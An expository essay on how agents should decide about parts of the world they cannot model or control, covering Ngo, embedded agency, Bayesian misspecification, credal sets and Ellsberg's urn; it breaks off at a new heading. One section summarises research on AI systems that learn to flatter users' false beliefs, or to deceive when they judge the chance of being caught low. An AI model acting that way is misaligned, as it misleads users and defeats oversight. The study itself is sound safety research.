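# How to Act Toward Parts of the World One Cannot Model or Control

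## The question and why it arises

Decision theory studies how an agent, meaning anything that chooses among possible acts in pursuit of a goal, ought to choose. In the textbook method, the agent lists the ways the world might be, gives each a credence (a degree of belief expressed as a single probability), works out how well each act would turn out in each of those worlds, and chooses the act with the highest average, weighted by credence. This method requires a complete list. No person, firm, animal or machine has one, because each is far smaller than the world it acts in, and there are parts of that world it can neither describe well enough to list nor control. How to act toward those parts is a question for decision theory and for agent foundations, a younger field that studies mathematically what it is to be an agent.

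In a 2026 essay, the AI researcher Richard Ngo asked how one should relate to the parts of the world that one cannot "directly model or control". He described this as the deepest version he had yet found of what his research is about. The word "relate" is usefully broad. A person can relate to a neighbour's temper by predicting it, by avoiding it or by befriending the neighbour, and only prediction is a matter of having better beliefs.

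A farmer lives below a dam and has enough seed for one field. The low field, by the river, yields a crop worth 10 if the dam's operator releases no water during the season, and nothing if he releases any. The high field yields a crop worth 6 either way. The operator follows some rules, but the farmer does not know them and cannot control the dam's gates.

| | No release | Release |
|---|---|---|
| Low field | 10 | 0 |
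| High field | 6 | 6 |

If she had a credence *p* that water will come, she could choose by comparing average values. The low field is worth 10(1 − *p*) on average, which is more than 6 whenever *p* is below 0.4. But she sees little reason to trust any particular value of *p*, and she isn't sure that the two columns cover everything the operator might do.

### From outside and from inside

Ngo describes two ways to view such a situation. In the first, which he calls the third-person view, the agent looks at the world from outside. It has a set of hypotheses of which exactly one is true, it multiplies credences by utilities, and it treats its chosen actions as the only way it affects anything. On this view, the farmer would list every rule the operator might be following and assign a credence to each.

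In the first-person view, the world is a stream of sensations, and there is no such set. The agent's main job is to learn partial, overlapping concepts that help predict and explain the stream. Babies start this way. Ngo also suggests thinking of a single cell, which takes in signals through its boundary, puts out actions, and has at most a few proto-concepts such as light, dark, food and danger. A cell inside a friendly body can safely be open to its surroundings, while a bacterium floating free should be more careful. He thinks adults are much closer to the cell than to an onlooker outside the world. The farmer's evidence supports this. She has damp soil in one corner of the field, a siren she has heard twice, and a neighbour's remark that the operator is a careful man, but she has no list of possible operators.

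The outside view offers a principled way to decide but has no place for anything missing from the list. Much is obviously missing when seen from inside, but that view offers no principled way to decide. Ngo wants a theory that joins the two, and he works with the idea of a hypothesis with holes in it. The farmer's hypothesis, for example, might describe the soil, the seed and the river in some detail but have a hole where the operator is. Ngo calls such a hole a Knightian region, after the economist Frank Knight, and his leading example is another agent smarter than oneself. He expects that holes come in degrees and that closer inspection will keep revealing more of them, as in a Sierpinski triangle, which is made by cutting a triangular hole out of a triangle, then out of each triangle that remains, and so on without end.

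The picture already implies that the farmer's ignorance about the operator should not make her doubt what she knows about her soil. Ngo proposes dealing with the hole itself by letting each region affect one's beliefs and actions as far as one trusts it. He doesn't say how to draw a region's border, which matters more than it may seem because it is far from obvious where "the operator" stops. The operator's employer, the price of electricity and the rain upstream could all arguably be inside the hole.

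### Why the list stays incomplete

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argued that the difficulty goes deeper than a lack of effort, so that even a cleverer or more patient farmer would face it. They illustrated this with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. Button presses go in, pixels come out, and he is clever enough to hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game he might be playing. He never has to think about himself, because he is not in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She has no controller or screen, is made of the same stuff as everything around her, and is smaller than the world she lives in.

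Emmy's simplest problem is the size of the world. A memory of *n* bits has 2ⁿ possible states. A world that contains that memory and one more bit has twice as many, so the memory cannot hold a separate record for each. An exact model of the world would also have to include an exact model of Emmy, and so of the model in her head. Compression weakens this argument slightly, because programmers can write a program that prints its own source code, and a very regular world might have a short exact description. But Emmy would still have to work out what follows from that description in time to act on it. The textbook method also requires her to hold an exact model of every way the world might be.

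AIXI, an idealised agent devised by Marcus Hutter, gets around this by being enormous. It considers every computer program that could be generating its observations and gives a program of length ℓ the weight 2^−ℓ, so that shorter programs count for more. It then chooses the actions with the highest expected reward under those weights. Under some assumptions, it does reasonably well in every environment that a computer could simulate. But no computer could run AIXI, so it is always computationally more powerful than the environments it considers. Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI's rationality depends on the agent being much bigger than its environment, which leaves out the feature they want to understand. They do not object that the design is impractical, since a theorist can learn a good deal from an idealisation nobody will ever run.

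The assumption that fails for Emmy has a name, realizability: the true world is among the hypotheses the agent considers. In symbols, if π is the agent's prior (its credences before any evidence) and μ is the true environment, realizability requires π(μ) > 0. The reason it matters lies in Bayes' rule, by which an agent revises its credence in a hypothesis *h* on evidence *e*:

P(*h* | *e*) = P(*e* | *h*) · P(*h*) / P(*e*)

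Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each hypothesis, so no evidence can raise a hypothesis that starts at zero. Suppose the farmer considers only two rules: the operator opens the gates when the reservoir passes a certain mark, or he opens them on fixed dates. In fact he opens them when electricity prices are high. Years of evidence will move her credence back and forth between two false rules. Statisticians call her set of hypotheses misspecified because it omits the true one. She may still predict fairly well, because a Bayesian learner keeps some but not all of its guarantees without realizability, the assumption that the true hypothesis is in the set.

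Game theorists express realizability by saying that a prior contains a "grain of truth". Demski and Garrabrant note that this condition is harder to meet in games than in ordinary learning. A lone learner can usually assume realizability without contradiction, even if the assumption is unrealistic, but the assumption can contradict itself when the world contains the agent or rivals who study the agent.

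Their example is a mapmaker who wants an accurate map of a road still under construction. The builders will see the map and deliberately build a road that doesn't match it. The task is impossible however large or clever the mapmaker is, because each map leads to a different road.

An agent can have the same kind of trouble with its own choice. Suppose it must choose between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill, wants only money, and knows its own program well enough to foresee which bill it will take. Suppose also that it is certain it will take the five. To evaluate taking the ten, it must average over the cases in which it takes the ten. Those cases have probability zero, so the formula for conditional probability gives 0/0.

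In a second version, which ends worse, the agent doesn't use probabilities. It searches for proofs about what each choice would bring, takes the five if it can prove that the five pays more, and otherwise takes the ten. Consider the statement "if I take the five I get 5, and if I take the ten I get 0". If the agent found a proof of it, it would take the five. The first half would then be true, and so would the second, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true. So the agent can prove that if the statement is provable, it is true. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, is that whenever one can prove this about a statement, one can prove the statement itself. Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the five. People don't seem to make this mistake, which Demski and Garrabrant take as a sign that human choice involves something that nobody yet knows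 how to write down. Their partial remedy for formal agents is to make the agent try each action occasionally, at moments it cannot predict, so that it learns the results from experience.

The remedy fails when others are watching. For example, someone might apply for a job as a security guard with an interviewer who is a superb judge of character. A theft committed as a random experiment might do little harm to the applicant's chances, since the interviewer could not have foreseen it, but being the sort of person who steals would lose the applicant the job. The experiment would therefore mislead the applicant about the effects of a habit of stealing. Ngo concludes that when agents model one another, a person's way of thinking affects the world not only through her actions, which the third-person view cannot account for.

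Rock-paper-scissors shows how quickly mutual modelling leads to contradiction. If both players want to win and each can predict the other better than chance, each player's prediction undermines the other's. The standard solution is an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player gains by changing only their own. Ngo replies that this helps only where all the players know that they are in an equilibrium, know that the others know it, and so on. He goes too far when he adds that game theory has nothing to offer on how players reach an equilibrium, because Brian Skyrms and others have modelled how deliberation might lead them there. But the condition about shared knowledge is a real restriction, since players such as the farmer and the operator may never have met. It is also unclear whether more intelligence would help the farmer much if operators were getting smarter at the same rate.

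### Predicting and steering

Ngo's question involves both modeling and control, and an agent can do one without the other. A model is whatever an agent uses to predict what will happen, including the effects of its own actions. Control is the ability to bring a quantity to a chosen value and keep it there, and it does not require a model.

A carpenter can predict what a familiar hammer will do and can make it do what she wants. Astronomers can predict an eclipse decades ahead but cannot change when it happens. Most cyclists can keep a bicycle upright without being able to say how its lean depends on the angle of the handlebars, and many would deny that turning right begins with a slight push to the left. (Whether a rider's nervous system nonetheless contains some form of model is disputed.) People often can neither predict nor control a stranger's plans.

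Economists have long distinguished prediction from control. Knight (1921), in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, a study of where business profits come from, listed "control of the future" and "increased power of prediction" as separate methods of dealing with uncertainty. He added that they are closely interrelated, since the chief practical use of knowledge is control. This is true often enough that the exceptions are easy to forget, such as eclipses, which people can predict but not control, and bicycles, which most riders can control without being able to explain how they balance.

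An unmodelled part of the world is one that an agent can neither represent adequately in its hypotheses nor steer directly. The operator is such a part for the farmer, although she might influence him indirectly by writing to him or complaining to his employer. She also has full control over how much he can hurt her, because she chooses the field.

### Risk, ambiguity and unawareness

Being unable to model something can mean several things, and writers on the subject often conflate them. Most later discussion starts from Knight's distinction between "risk", which can be measured, and "uncertainty", which cannot. A champagne maker does not know which bottles will burst, but he knows what proportion will, so he can record the breakage as an ordinary cost. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge his factory has no such proportion, because his case is so nearly unique that there are no similar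 cases in which to count failures. In a modern example from MIT News, an airline might put the risk of an accident at one in 20 million takeoffs, but nobody can set accurate odds on the state of the airline business thirty years from now.

The line between risk and uncertainty is less sharp than people often assume. Knight distinguished probabilities that one calculates, as with a perfect die, from those that one counts, as with house fires, and both from mere estimates, but he held that counted cases shade into unique ones through "all gradations". *Knightian uncertainty* (2021), an article in the *Cambridge Journal of Economics*, takes this continuum to be central to his view, so that many real problems mix risk and uncertainty. Knight also conceded that someone who faces a single isolated decision will express her opinion as odds and feel about them as she would about any other odds, and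 that whether the uncertainty is measurable makes no difference to her conduct. People who cite him tend to leave this out. His example is a man who must bet on the next ball drawn from an urn of red and black balls in unknown numbers. Knight thought the man has to act as if the chances were equal.

Later writers have split Knight's "uncertainty" into ambiguity, where the agent knows the possible outcomes but not their probabilities, as with the urn, and unawareness, where the agent has never thought of some of the possible outcomes. Knight wrote mostly as if people know what might happen, though he mentioned in passing events "so revolutionary and unexpected by any one" that one can hardly call them errors of judgment. *Three Kinds of Not-Knowing* summarises a similar threefold division that the economist Richard Zeckhauser makes for investors, between measurable risk, uncertainty about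 known outcomes, and ignorance of outcomes that nobody can yet list.

The farmer could be in any of these conditions. If she had records of eighty seasons, with a release in twenty of them, and good reason to think that the operator's rules had not changed, she would face risk, and the low field would be worth 7.5 on average. With no records, she would face ambiguity, because she would know that the water might or might not come but not how likely either was. Suppose instead that the operator drains the reservoir for repairs, and that the spring which waters the high field turns out to depend on it. Neither column of her table covers this case. The 6 that she took for certain was certain only in the cases the table covered, and she could not have told from the table that one was missing.

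Ngo uses "Knightian uncertainty" more broadly than Knight did, to mean uncertainty about possibilities that one cannot fully represent, which includes both unawareness and ambiguity. He admits that a theory of it sounds like a contradiction in terms, since people usually define Knightian uncertainty as the kind that nobody can quantify. He replies that even if probabilities cannot quantify it, something else might. He used the term differently in an earlier essay, *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms*, which recommended that people adjust the credences they report to allow for gaps in their thinking. For example, someone who cannot imagine any plausible future in which humans and aliens cooperate should still report a 10, 20 or 30 per cent chance of cooperation, rather than a number close to zero, if she thinks the subject is full of such gaps. In the 2026 essay, he wants to keep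 these gaps explicit instead of absorbing them into a probability.

### Six answers

People who have worked on the problem would give the farmer different advice. A Bayesian would still have her assign a probability to a release, using whatever evidence she has, and plant the field with the higher expected value. Someone who puts safety first would tell her to plant the field whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Another school would have her learn whatever part of the operator's behaviour proves predictable and assume nothing about the rest. She might do without any theory of the operator and follow a simple rule that lets results correct her mistakes, such as moving uphill after a flooded season. Ngo would have her let the operator's warnings and assurances shape her plans to the degree that she trusts him. Or she could leave him out of the decision wherever her ignorance gives her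 no reason to prefer one field to the other, and leave the dam alone because she does not know what meddling with it would do.

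## Give every unknown a probability

The Bayesian answer is that the farmer needs no special attitude toward the operator. She does not know whether he will release water, and credences exist for exactly that purpose. The less she knows, the more evenly she should spread her credence, but she should choose her field by the same method she would use for a bet on a coin. If P(*s*) is her credence in a state of the world *s*, and the utility u(*a*, *s*) measures how good act *a* would be in that state, she should choose the act with the highest expected utility:

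EU(*a*) = Σ P(*s*) · u(*a*, *s*), summed over all states *s*

This gives the same values as her earlier comparison, 10(1 − *p*) for the low field and 6 for the alternative, so she plants the low field if *p*, the probability she assigns to a release, is below 0.4.

If she does not know *p*, a Bayesian will tell her to treat it as one more unknown and average over its possible values. Suppose she thinks the operator might release water in one, three or six seasons out of ten, and finds these rates equally likely. Her credence in a release this season is then the average, one third, which makes the low field worth about 6.7. Only the average matters for a single season, so she should plant the same field as a farmer who is certain that the rate is one third.

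Ignorance does change how valuable it is for her to learn more. With a perfect forecast, she would plant the low field in dry seasons and the high field in wet ones, and average about 8.7. The forecast is worth up to 2 to her, a third of the high field's crop. If she were nearly sure that no water would come, with *p* at 0.02, it would be worth only 0.12. So a Bayesian who knows little has good reason to write to the operator.

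### The betting argument

Credences obey the rules of probability if none is below 0 or above 1, certain truths get 1, and the credence that one or other of two incompatible claims is true equals the sum of the credences in each. Bayesians call such credences coherent. The best-known argument for coherence goes back to the philosopher Frank Ramsey and the statistician Bruno de Finetti, and Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* sets it out in steps much like these:

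1. Someone with credence *q* in a claim regards *q* as a fair price for a ticket that pays 1 if the claim is true, and is willing either to buy or to sell the ticket at that price.
2. If her credences break the rules of probability, a bookmaker can put together a set of tickets, each at her own fair price, on which she loses money whatever happens.
3. Being open to a sure loss of this kind is a defect in her credences.
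4. Her credences should therefore obey the rules of probability.

Suppose the farmer has a credence of 0.6 that water will come and also 0.6 that it won't. A bookmaker sells her a ticket on each for 1.20 in total. Exactly one ticket pays 1, so she loses 0.20. If both credences are 0.4, he buys the two tickets from her for 0.80 and collects 1. Step 2 is a theorem. In 1955, Lehman and Kemeny independently proved its converse, that no finite set of such bets guarantees a loss to someone whose credences obey the rules.

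The other steps are more open to dispute. The farmer can decline to bet, and she may never meet a clever bookmaker. The philosopher Alan Hájek pointed out that incoherent credences also guarantee their owner a gain if the bookmaker takes the wrong side of the bets, so a parallel argument would recommend incoherence. He repairs the original argument by having the agent accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. Logic raises a worse difficulty for an agent smaller than her world. If the rules require credence 1 in every logical truth, someone with a credence of 0.5 in a theorem that nobody has yet proved is open to a sure loss, although 0.5 may be what her evidence supports. Logical induction, a theory of credences for reasoners with limited computing time, starts from this problem.

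The argument depends mainly on the single price in step 1. Suppose the farmer would pay up to 0.3 for a ticket on a release and would sell one for no less than 0.5. No bookmaker can guarantee himself a profit from her, because every bet she accepts would look favourable at a credence of 0.4. The argument therefore assumes that she has exact credences and shows only that they should fit together. In *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, Binmore (2017) doubts that any financier or industrialist ever felt bound to take one side or the other of every bet. Coherence also doesn't ensure accuracy, since a farmer who puts the chance of a release at 0.01 is as coherent as one who puts it at 0.99.

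### Surprises without a second kind of uncertainty

Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has defended the Bayesian answer against people who invoke Knightian uncertainty. He thinks the phrase covers a few ordinary shortcomings of any reasoner with limited time and memory, who may never think of the right hypothesis or may be unable to work out exactly what probability she assigns to something. In his view, neither problem calls for a second kind of uncertainty.

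He grants that the surprises are real. Very few people in the 1940s foresaw the personal computer. An ideal reasoner that considered every computable hypothesis would sometimes be surprised, but never because it had left out a likely hypothesis. People constantly leave out hypotheses that seem obvious in hindsight, because nobody thought of them even though the evidence already pointed to them. A Bayesian who knows she does this should put a good deal of credence on "something I have not thought of". She should put more resources into finding information and new ideas, delay decisions when waiting does little harm, and expect her credences to change a lot.

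His example is whether there will be a cure for Alzheimer's disease in seventy years. Someone who starts at 50 per cent can't list the surprises of the next seventy years, but she can ask whether surprises tend to make cures easier to find. If she thinks they do, she raises her probability. If she has no idea, she stays at 50 per cent, even though she expects to hold a quite different probability in thirty-five years. This is coherent as long as she can't foresee the direction of the change, because her present probability has to equal the average of those she expects to hold later. She can think it equally likely that she will end up at 20 or 80 per cent, but if she expects her probability to rise on average, she should raise it now.

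Most people could say roughly how many million years ago a particular Tyrannosaurus lived but would balk at naming the minute it was born. Soares imagines a game in which the survival of the world depends on their naming a minute. Although the demand is absurd, their best answer is the minute they think is as likely to fall before the birth as after it. Refusing to answer also has consequences, just as a farmer who plants neither of two fields will have no harvest.

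I think a fair reading is that a Bayesian can imitate much of the caution that other schools recommend.

 This caution still depends on her having some opinion about which way surprises tend to go, and about the operator she may have none.

### Something she has not thought of

Philosophers of science call "something I have not thought of" the catch-all hypothesis. Adding it makes any list of hypotheses complete by definition, and the farmer can give it a credence like any other entry. But it predicts nothing, so the farmer cannot work out how probable the evidence would be if it were true, which Bayes' rule requires, or how valuable each act would be, which calculating expected utility requires.

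Suppose she gives the unlisted cases a credence of 0.1 and divides the other 0.9 between her two columns, with three tenths of that 0.9 going to a release. Let *x* be the low field's yield in the unlisted cases and *y* the high field's.

| | Expected value with 0.1 on the catch-all | With 0.5 on the catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| Low field | 6.3 + 0.1*x* | 3.5 + 0.5*x* |
| High field | 5.4 + 0.1*y* | 3.0 + 0.5*y* |

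If she gives the catch-all a probability of 0.1, she should plant the low field unless the high field would do better by more than 9 in the cases she can't describe. That is nearly a whole crop, so she can probably ignore those cases. If she gives it 0.5, a difference of 1 is enough to change her choice, and she has no way to estimate the difference. If the unlisted cases include one in which the dam bursts while she is working by the river, even a probability of 0.1 may be too high to ignore.

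In *Communicating effectively under Knightian norms* (2023), Ngo proposed that people adjust the credences they state to allow for error in their models. He wrote in the endnotes that possibilities people can't conceive of seldom guide their actions, and that the best plan is usually the one their actual models support best. He still wanted people to report the adjustment, partly because it is hard to tell where ordinary uncertainty stops. He said they should estimate the size of the adjustment from the kind of evidence behind a model, such as how long they have thought about the subject and how many of the model's predictions have come true.

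Ngo gave no formula. The simplest would be a weighted average of the model's answer and some fallback figure. If the farmer's best theory of the operator gives *p* = 0.1, and she puts a weight of 0.3 on the theory being badly wrong and falls back on 0.5 in that case, she should state 0.22 and plant the low field. She would change fields only if that weight were above 0.75. The result depends heavily on the fallback figure. One commenter on the essay objected for this reason that doubt about a model is reassuring only if one's prior is reassuring too.

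Ngo also recognized that some questions rest on concepts that are wrong or leave out concepts nobody has yet. Nobody can give a sensible credence about the weight of phlogiston, the substance that chemists once believed burning things gave off. Someone in 1823 who wondered which science would be advancing fastest in 2023 would have had no concept of computer science. For such cases he preferred dividing credence among "true", "false" and "neither". People usually add the "neither" share to "false", which he admitted is unprincipled. He advised them to describe their models instead of giving numbers.

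### Savage's small worlds

The statistician Leonard Savage gave the Bayesian method its standard foundation in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), where he proved that anyone whose choices meet certain consistency conditions acts as if she had credences and utilities and maximised expected utility. He also limited where the theory applies. In Probability Management's *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), Savage's son recalls that his father favoured the proverb "Look before you leap" over "You can cross that bridge when you come to it." For Savage, looking before leaping meant deciding in advance what to do in every contingency, and he conceded that it is "utterly beyond our power to plan a picnic" in this way. *Making decisions in large worlds* defines a small world as one in which it is always feasible to look first; in a large world, some decisions have to wait until the situation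 arises.

Binmore reports that Savage thought it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to use the theory outside small worlds. In his own book, Savage uses these words about choosing one policy for a whole life down to the last detail. He thought people had to use judgment and experience to isolate small worlds from the large one, and had no general rule for doing so.

Binmore explains the limit by arguing that consistency has little value by itself. Physicists accept two theories that contradict each other because each predicts accurately in its own domain. Consistency becomes valuable through the work a person does to reach it. She makes snap judgments about what she would believe if various things happened, notices that they conflict, and revises them until they fit. Savage did this himself after the French economist Maurice Allais caught him giving inconsistent answers to a puzzle about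 lotteries. Credences revised like this deserve some trust because the person holding them has tested them against everything that might happen.

Nobody can finish the testing in a large world. When the farmer meets something she never examined, such as a dry spring in the high field, she would be foolish to apply Bayes' rule to credences she formed without considering it. She should think again, and she could reach any conclusion. Binmore adds that more effort beforehand would not solve the problem, since nobody blames Newton for failing to consider that speeds near that of light do not simply add.

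He disputes the claim that Bayesian decision theory is the only rational way to decide in all situations. He considers it as good a modelling tool as any other, and he doesn't object to priors that have worked well in similar cases. A farmer might therefore use it even in a large world, and hope that experience will make up for an incomplete list.

### Learning from a list without the truth on it

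Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out where experience leads such a learner. The answer uses relative entropy, a measure of how badly a hypothesis *h* predicts data that the truth *t* generates:

D(*t* ‖ *h*) = Σ *t*(*x*) · ln(*t*(*x*) / *h*(*x*)), summed over possible observations *x*

The relative entropy of a hypothesis *h* from the truth is zero if *h* matches the truth, and large if *h* gives a low probability to things that happen often. Under certain conditions, a Bayesian's credence ends up entirely on the hypotheses on her list with the least relative entropy from the truth. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, proved a result of this kind for a much wider class of models and gave conditions that determine how fast the credence concentrates.

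Suppose the farmer considers only two rates of release, 0.1 and 0.9, while the true rate is 0.45, and that she sees every release whichever field she plants. The relative entropies are about 0.41 for 0.1 and 0.63 for 0.9, so by Berk's result she settles on 0.1. Each dry season multiplies the odds in favour of 0.1 by nine, and each release divides them by nine. A typical hundred seasons contain 55 dry ones and 45 releases, and the ten extra dry seasons multiply the odds by 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion. She is now all but certain that water comes one season in ten, and further seasons only make her more certain. She therefore plants the low field, expecting 9, but gets 5.5 on average, less than the 6 she could have had from the high field.

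Anyone looking over her records would see that she was wrong, since she expected about ten releases and saw forty-five. But Bayes' rule only compares the hypotheses on her list with one another, and 0.9 fits the data even worse than 0.1, so the rule still favors 0.1. A statistician would check whether either hypothesis fits the data at all and reject both, though that check is not part of Bayes' rule. The catch-all would help her only if she gave it a prediction. If she took it to mean that a release is as likely as not, it would soon become far more probable than the other two and she would rightly move uphill, but it would then be an ordinary hypothesis with *p* = 0.5.

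An incomplete list of hypotheses does not always lead to the wrong decision. If the true rate were below 0.4, she would settle on 0.1 and rightly plant the low field, and if it were above 0.5, she would settle on 0.9 and rightly plant the high one. She would choose the wrong field only if the rate were between 0.4 and 0.5, because she would still settle on 0.1 and plant the low field. At exactly 0.5, the two hypotheses are equally far from the truth, and her credence would swing between near-certainty of one and near-certainty of the other for as long as she farmed. Berk gave an example showing that a learner's credences may never converge if the truth is not among her hypotheses.

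A farmer who learned more slowly would do better. In *Non-Bayesian Learning in Misspecified Models*, Bervoets, Faure and Renou (2024) studied a learner who moves only part of the way from her old credences to the ones Bayes' rule gives, and a smaller part each time, for example 1/*n* of the way at the *n*th observation. They proved that her predictions converge to the best mixture of the hypotheses on her list, whereas a Bayesian's converge to the best single hypothesis. A rate of 0.45 is a mixture of 0.1 and 0.9 with weights of 0.5625 and 0.4375. So although both of her hypotheses would still be false, the slower farmer would end up predicting a release with probability 0.45, value the low field at 5.5 and plant the high one.

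This counts against the idea that Bayes' rule is always the best way to learn, though a Bayesian has a good answer. Bervoets and colleagues point out that someone who had all the mixtures on her list from the start would learn the same thing by Bayes' rule. So the farmer could fix her error with a longer list, if she knew which entries were missing and had enough computing power to use them.

### When the learner's acts select the evidence

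The farmer sees every release, whatever she plants, but many learners see only the results of their own actions. A misspecified model can therefore persist in more ways. *Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applied the economists Ignacio Esponda and Demian Pouzo's theory of such learners to AI systems that learn from approval.

Their central example is a system that can either agree with a user's false belief or correct it. Each reply wins approval with some fixed probability, and the two probabilities are independent facts about the world. The system's model has a single dial, θ. It assumes that agreeing wins approval with probability θ and that correcting wins it with probability 1 − θ, so it can't represent a user who likes both or neither. Suppose that agreeing really wins approval 70 per cent of the time and correcting 90 per cent. A system that always agrees learns that θ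 is 0.7, infers that correcting would succeed only 30 per cent of the time, and goes on agreeing. A system that always corrects learns that θ is 0.1 and goes on correcting. Xu and colleagues proved that the outcome depends on which side of one half each probability falls:

| True approval rates | System with one dial | System with a correct model |
|---|---|---|
| Agreeing above ½, correcting below ½ | Agrees | Agrees |
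| Agreeing below ½, correcting above ½ | Corrects | Corrects |
| Both above ½ | Either habit sustains itself | Does whichever wins more approval |
| Both below ½ | Switches back and forth | Does whichever wins more approval |

They tested this on six language models, including GPT-5 Nano and Gemini 2.5 Flash. At each step, the model received a question, such as whether the earth is flat, along with its last ten choices and scores. It then chose to agree with the user or correct them, and got a score of 0 or 1. The experimenters did ten runs of 50 steps at each point on a ten-by-ten grid of the two approval rates. The models almost always corrected the user where the theory predicts they should. Their behaviour varied most between runs where one or both of the other outcomes were possible, and they switched choices most often where both rates were low.

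The pattern fits the theorem, but it is weak evidence that a single internal setting controls the models' behavior. A player with no model of the game, who repeats whatever just earned a point and switches after a failure, would also switch most often when points are rare.

A second theorem concerns an agent choosing between honesty, which gives a certain reward of 10, and deception, which gives 100 if it succeeds and −100 if someone catches it. Deception has the higher expected reward only if the risk of detection is below 0.45. Suppose the true risk is higher, and the agent can consider only risks within some interval. If the whole interval lies below 0.45, the agent deceives forever, because failures can't raise its estimate above the top of the interval. If the whole interval lies above 0.45, it stays honest. If the interval contains 0.45, the agent can stay honest, since it never learns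 the risk if it never deceives. But nothing it observes rules out the belief that the risk is below 0.45, which would lead it to deceive.

A false model can therefore keep an agent honest. If the agent can't imagine the risk of getting caught being below 0.9, it stays honest even when the true risk is 0.6. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the result isn't decided solely by whether the interval contains the true risk, and they recommend building AI systems that can't hold optimistic beliefs about getting caught. In their experiment, models with an "overconfident" prompt deceived almost every time even as detection became certain, and models with a "pessimistic" prompt hardly ever did even when there was no risk. But the prompts supplied the beliefs, so the experiment may show mainly that these models give more weight to an instruction than to ten rounds of evidence.

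### Whether the number must be exact

This reasoning assumes that the farmer has a credence to start from. Anthony DiGiovanni argued in 2025 that often she should not have an exact one. On some questions the evidence is so thin or mixed that it gives no reason to prefer 0.35 to 0.45. If she picks 0.35, she plants the low field, and if she picks 0.45, she plants the high one, so her choice depends on a difference her evidence doesn't support. Averaging several numbers leaves her with the same problem, because she must then choose the weights. The betting argument doesn't help either, since 0.35 and 0.45 are equally coherent. DiGiovanni would have her represent her beliefs with a credal set, the whole range of probabilities that her evidence allows.

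If that range runs from 0.3 to 0.5, the low field is worth between 5 and 7, so her beliefs don't determine whether it is better than the high field, which is worth 6. If her credence were exactly 0.4, she would be indifferent between the two fields, and adding 0.1 to the high field's value would make her prefer it. But many people in her position would feel just as torn at 6.1 as at 6, and a range describes this better than a single probability does.

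The Bayesian reply is that she must plant something. If she chooses the low field, she acts like someone whose credence is at most 0.4, and she might as well settle on the number deliberately. The reply gains force when choices come in numbers. Suppose a neighbour offers her one ticket that pays 1 if water comes and another that pays 1 if it doesn't, each for 0.45, and her range runs from 0.3 to 0.7. If she buys only what looks favourable across the whole range, and considers each ticket alone, she turns down both, although together they cost 0.90 and are certain to pay 1. (She would buy them if she considered them as a pair.)

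But having to act does not give the farmer new evidence. If she plants the low field, she may have a credence of 0.1 or 0.39, or she may have tossed a coin, and the need to plant doesn't show which of these would have been reasonable. The Bayesian is right that a decision needs some way of getting from beliefs to a single act. One way is to pick a number from the range and maximise expected value, but a farmer who would be ruined by a lost crop might prefer to base her decision on the worst number in the range.

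## Guard against the worst case

Under one old proposal, a farmer who holds a range of probabilities should judge each act by the probabilities in that range least favorable to it and choose the act that does best on this test, even if another act would do better under other probabilities in the range. The best-known argument for this starts from an urn example in which many careful people do not choose as if they had exact probabilities.

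### Ellsberg's urn

Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, imagined an urn that holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other sixty are black or yellow in unknown proportions. Someone draws one ball, and there are four possible bets:

| Bet on | Red | Black | Yellow | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | $100 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| Black | 0 | $100 | 0 | 0 to 2/3 |
| Red or yellow | $100 | 0 | $100 | 1/3 to 1 |
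| Black or yellow | 0 | $100 | $100 | 2/3 |

Most of the people he asked would rather bet on red than on black, but would rather bet on black or yellow than on red or yellow. Both times they pick the bet whose odds they know. If they had credences, the first choice would mean that P(red) > P(black). The second would mean that P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), and so that P(black) > P(red), which contradicts the first. Their attitude to money can't explain the choices either, because every bet has the same two prizes.

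The choices violate Savage's sure-thing principle. If two acts give the same result in some state of the world, that shared result should not affect which act a person prefers. Both bets in the first pair pay nothing on yellow, and both in the second pay $100. The pairs are otherwise the same, so anyone who prefers red in the first pair should prefer red or yellow in the second.

A choice that breaks a rule is weak evidence against the rule if the person would reverse it on reflection, so Ellsberg put the bets to leading decision theorists and gave them time to think. Some kept to the rule, some broke it and felt guilty, and some broke it and stood by their choices. Savage was in the last group, although he had earlier corrected his answers to Allais's puzzle. Ellsberg described people in this group as acting as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates suggest,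 though they don't expect the worst.

The decision theorist Howard Raiffa replied by using a coin toss to combine the bets into two packages. In the first, heads gives a bet on red and tails gives a bet on black or yellow. In the second, heads gives a bet on black and tails gives a bet on red or yellow. Someone with the common preferences prefers the first package's bet however the coin lands, so it seems that she should prefer the first package. Yet whichever ball is drawn, each package wins on exactly one side of the coin, so both offer an even chance of winning. Ellsberg answered that the packages pose a different choice from the original one. I think he was right, because the second package combines two bets with unknown odds so that the unknowns cancel out. But his answer means that anyone who defends the common choices has to give up the plausible principle that someone who prefers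 one package's bet however the coin lands should prefer that package.

Later experiments suggest that the pattern is real but not universal. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets, each of which paid out in one of three states. The subjects knew that one state had a probability of one third, but not how the other two shared the remaining two thirds. A single probability distribution better explained the choices of 44.8 per cent of the subjects, and a model of ambiguity better explained those of 42.9 per cent. *How Much Ambiguity Aversion* (Binmore, Stewart and Voorhoeve) looked for the odds at which people became indifferent between the known and unknown bets, and found that ambiguity aversion played only a secondary part. These results count against treating Ellsberg's pattern as simply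 what thoughtful people do, though they do not settle which choices are sensible.

### The maxmin rule

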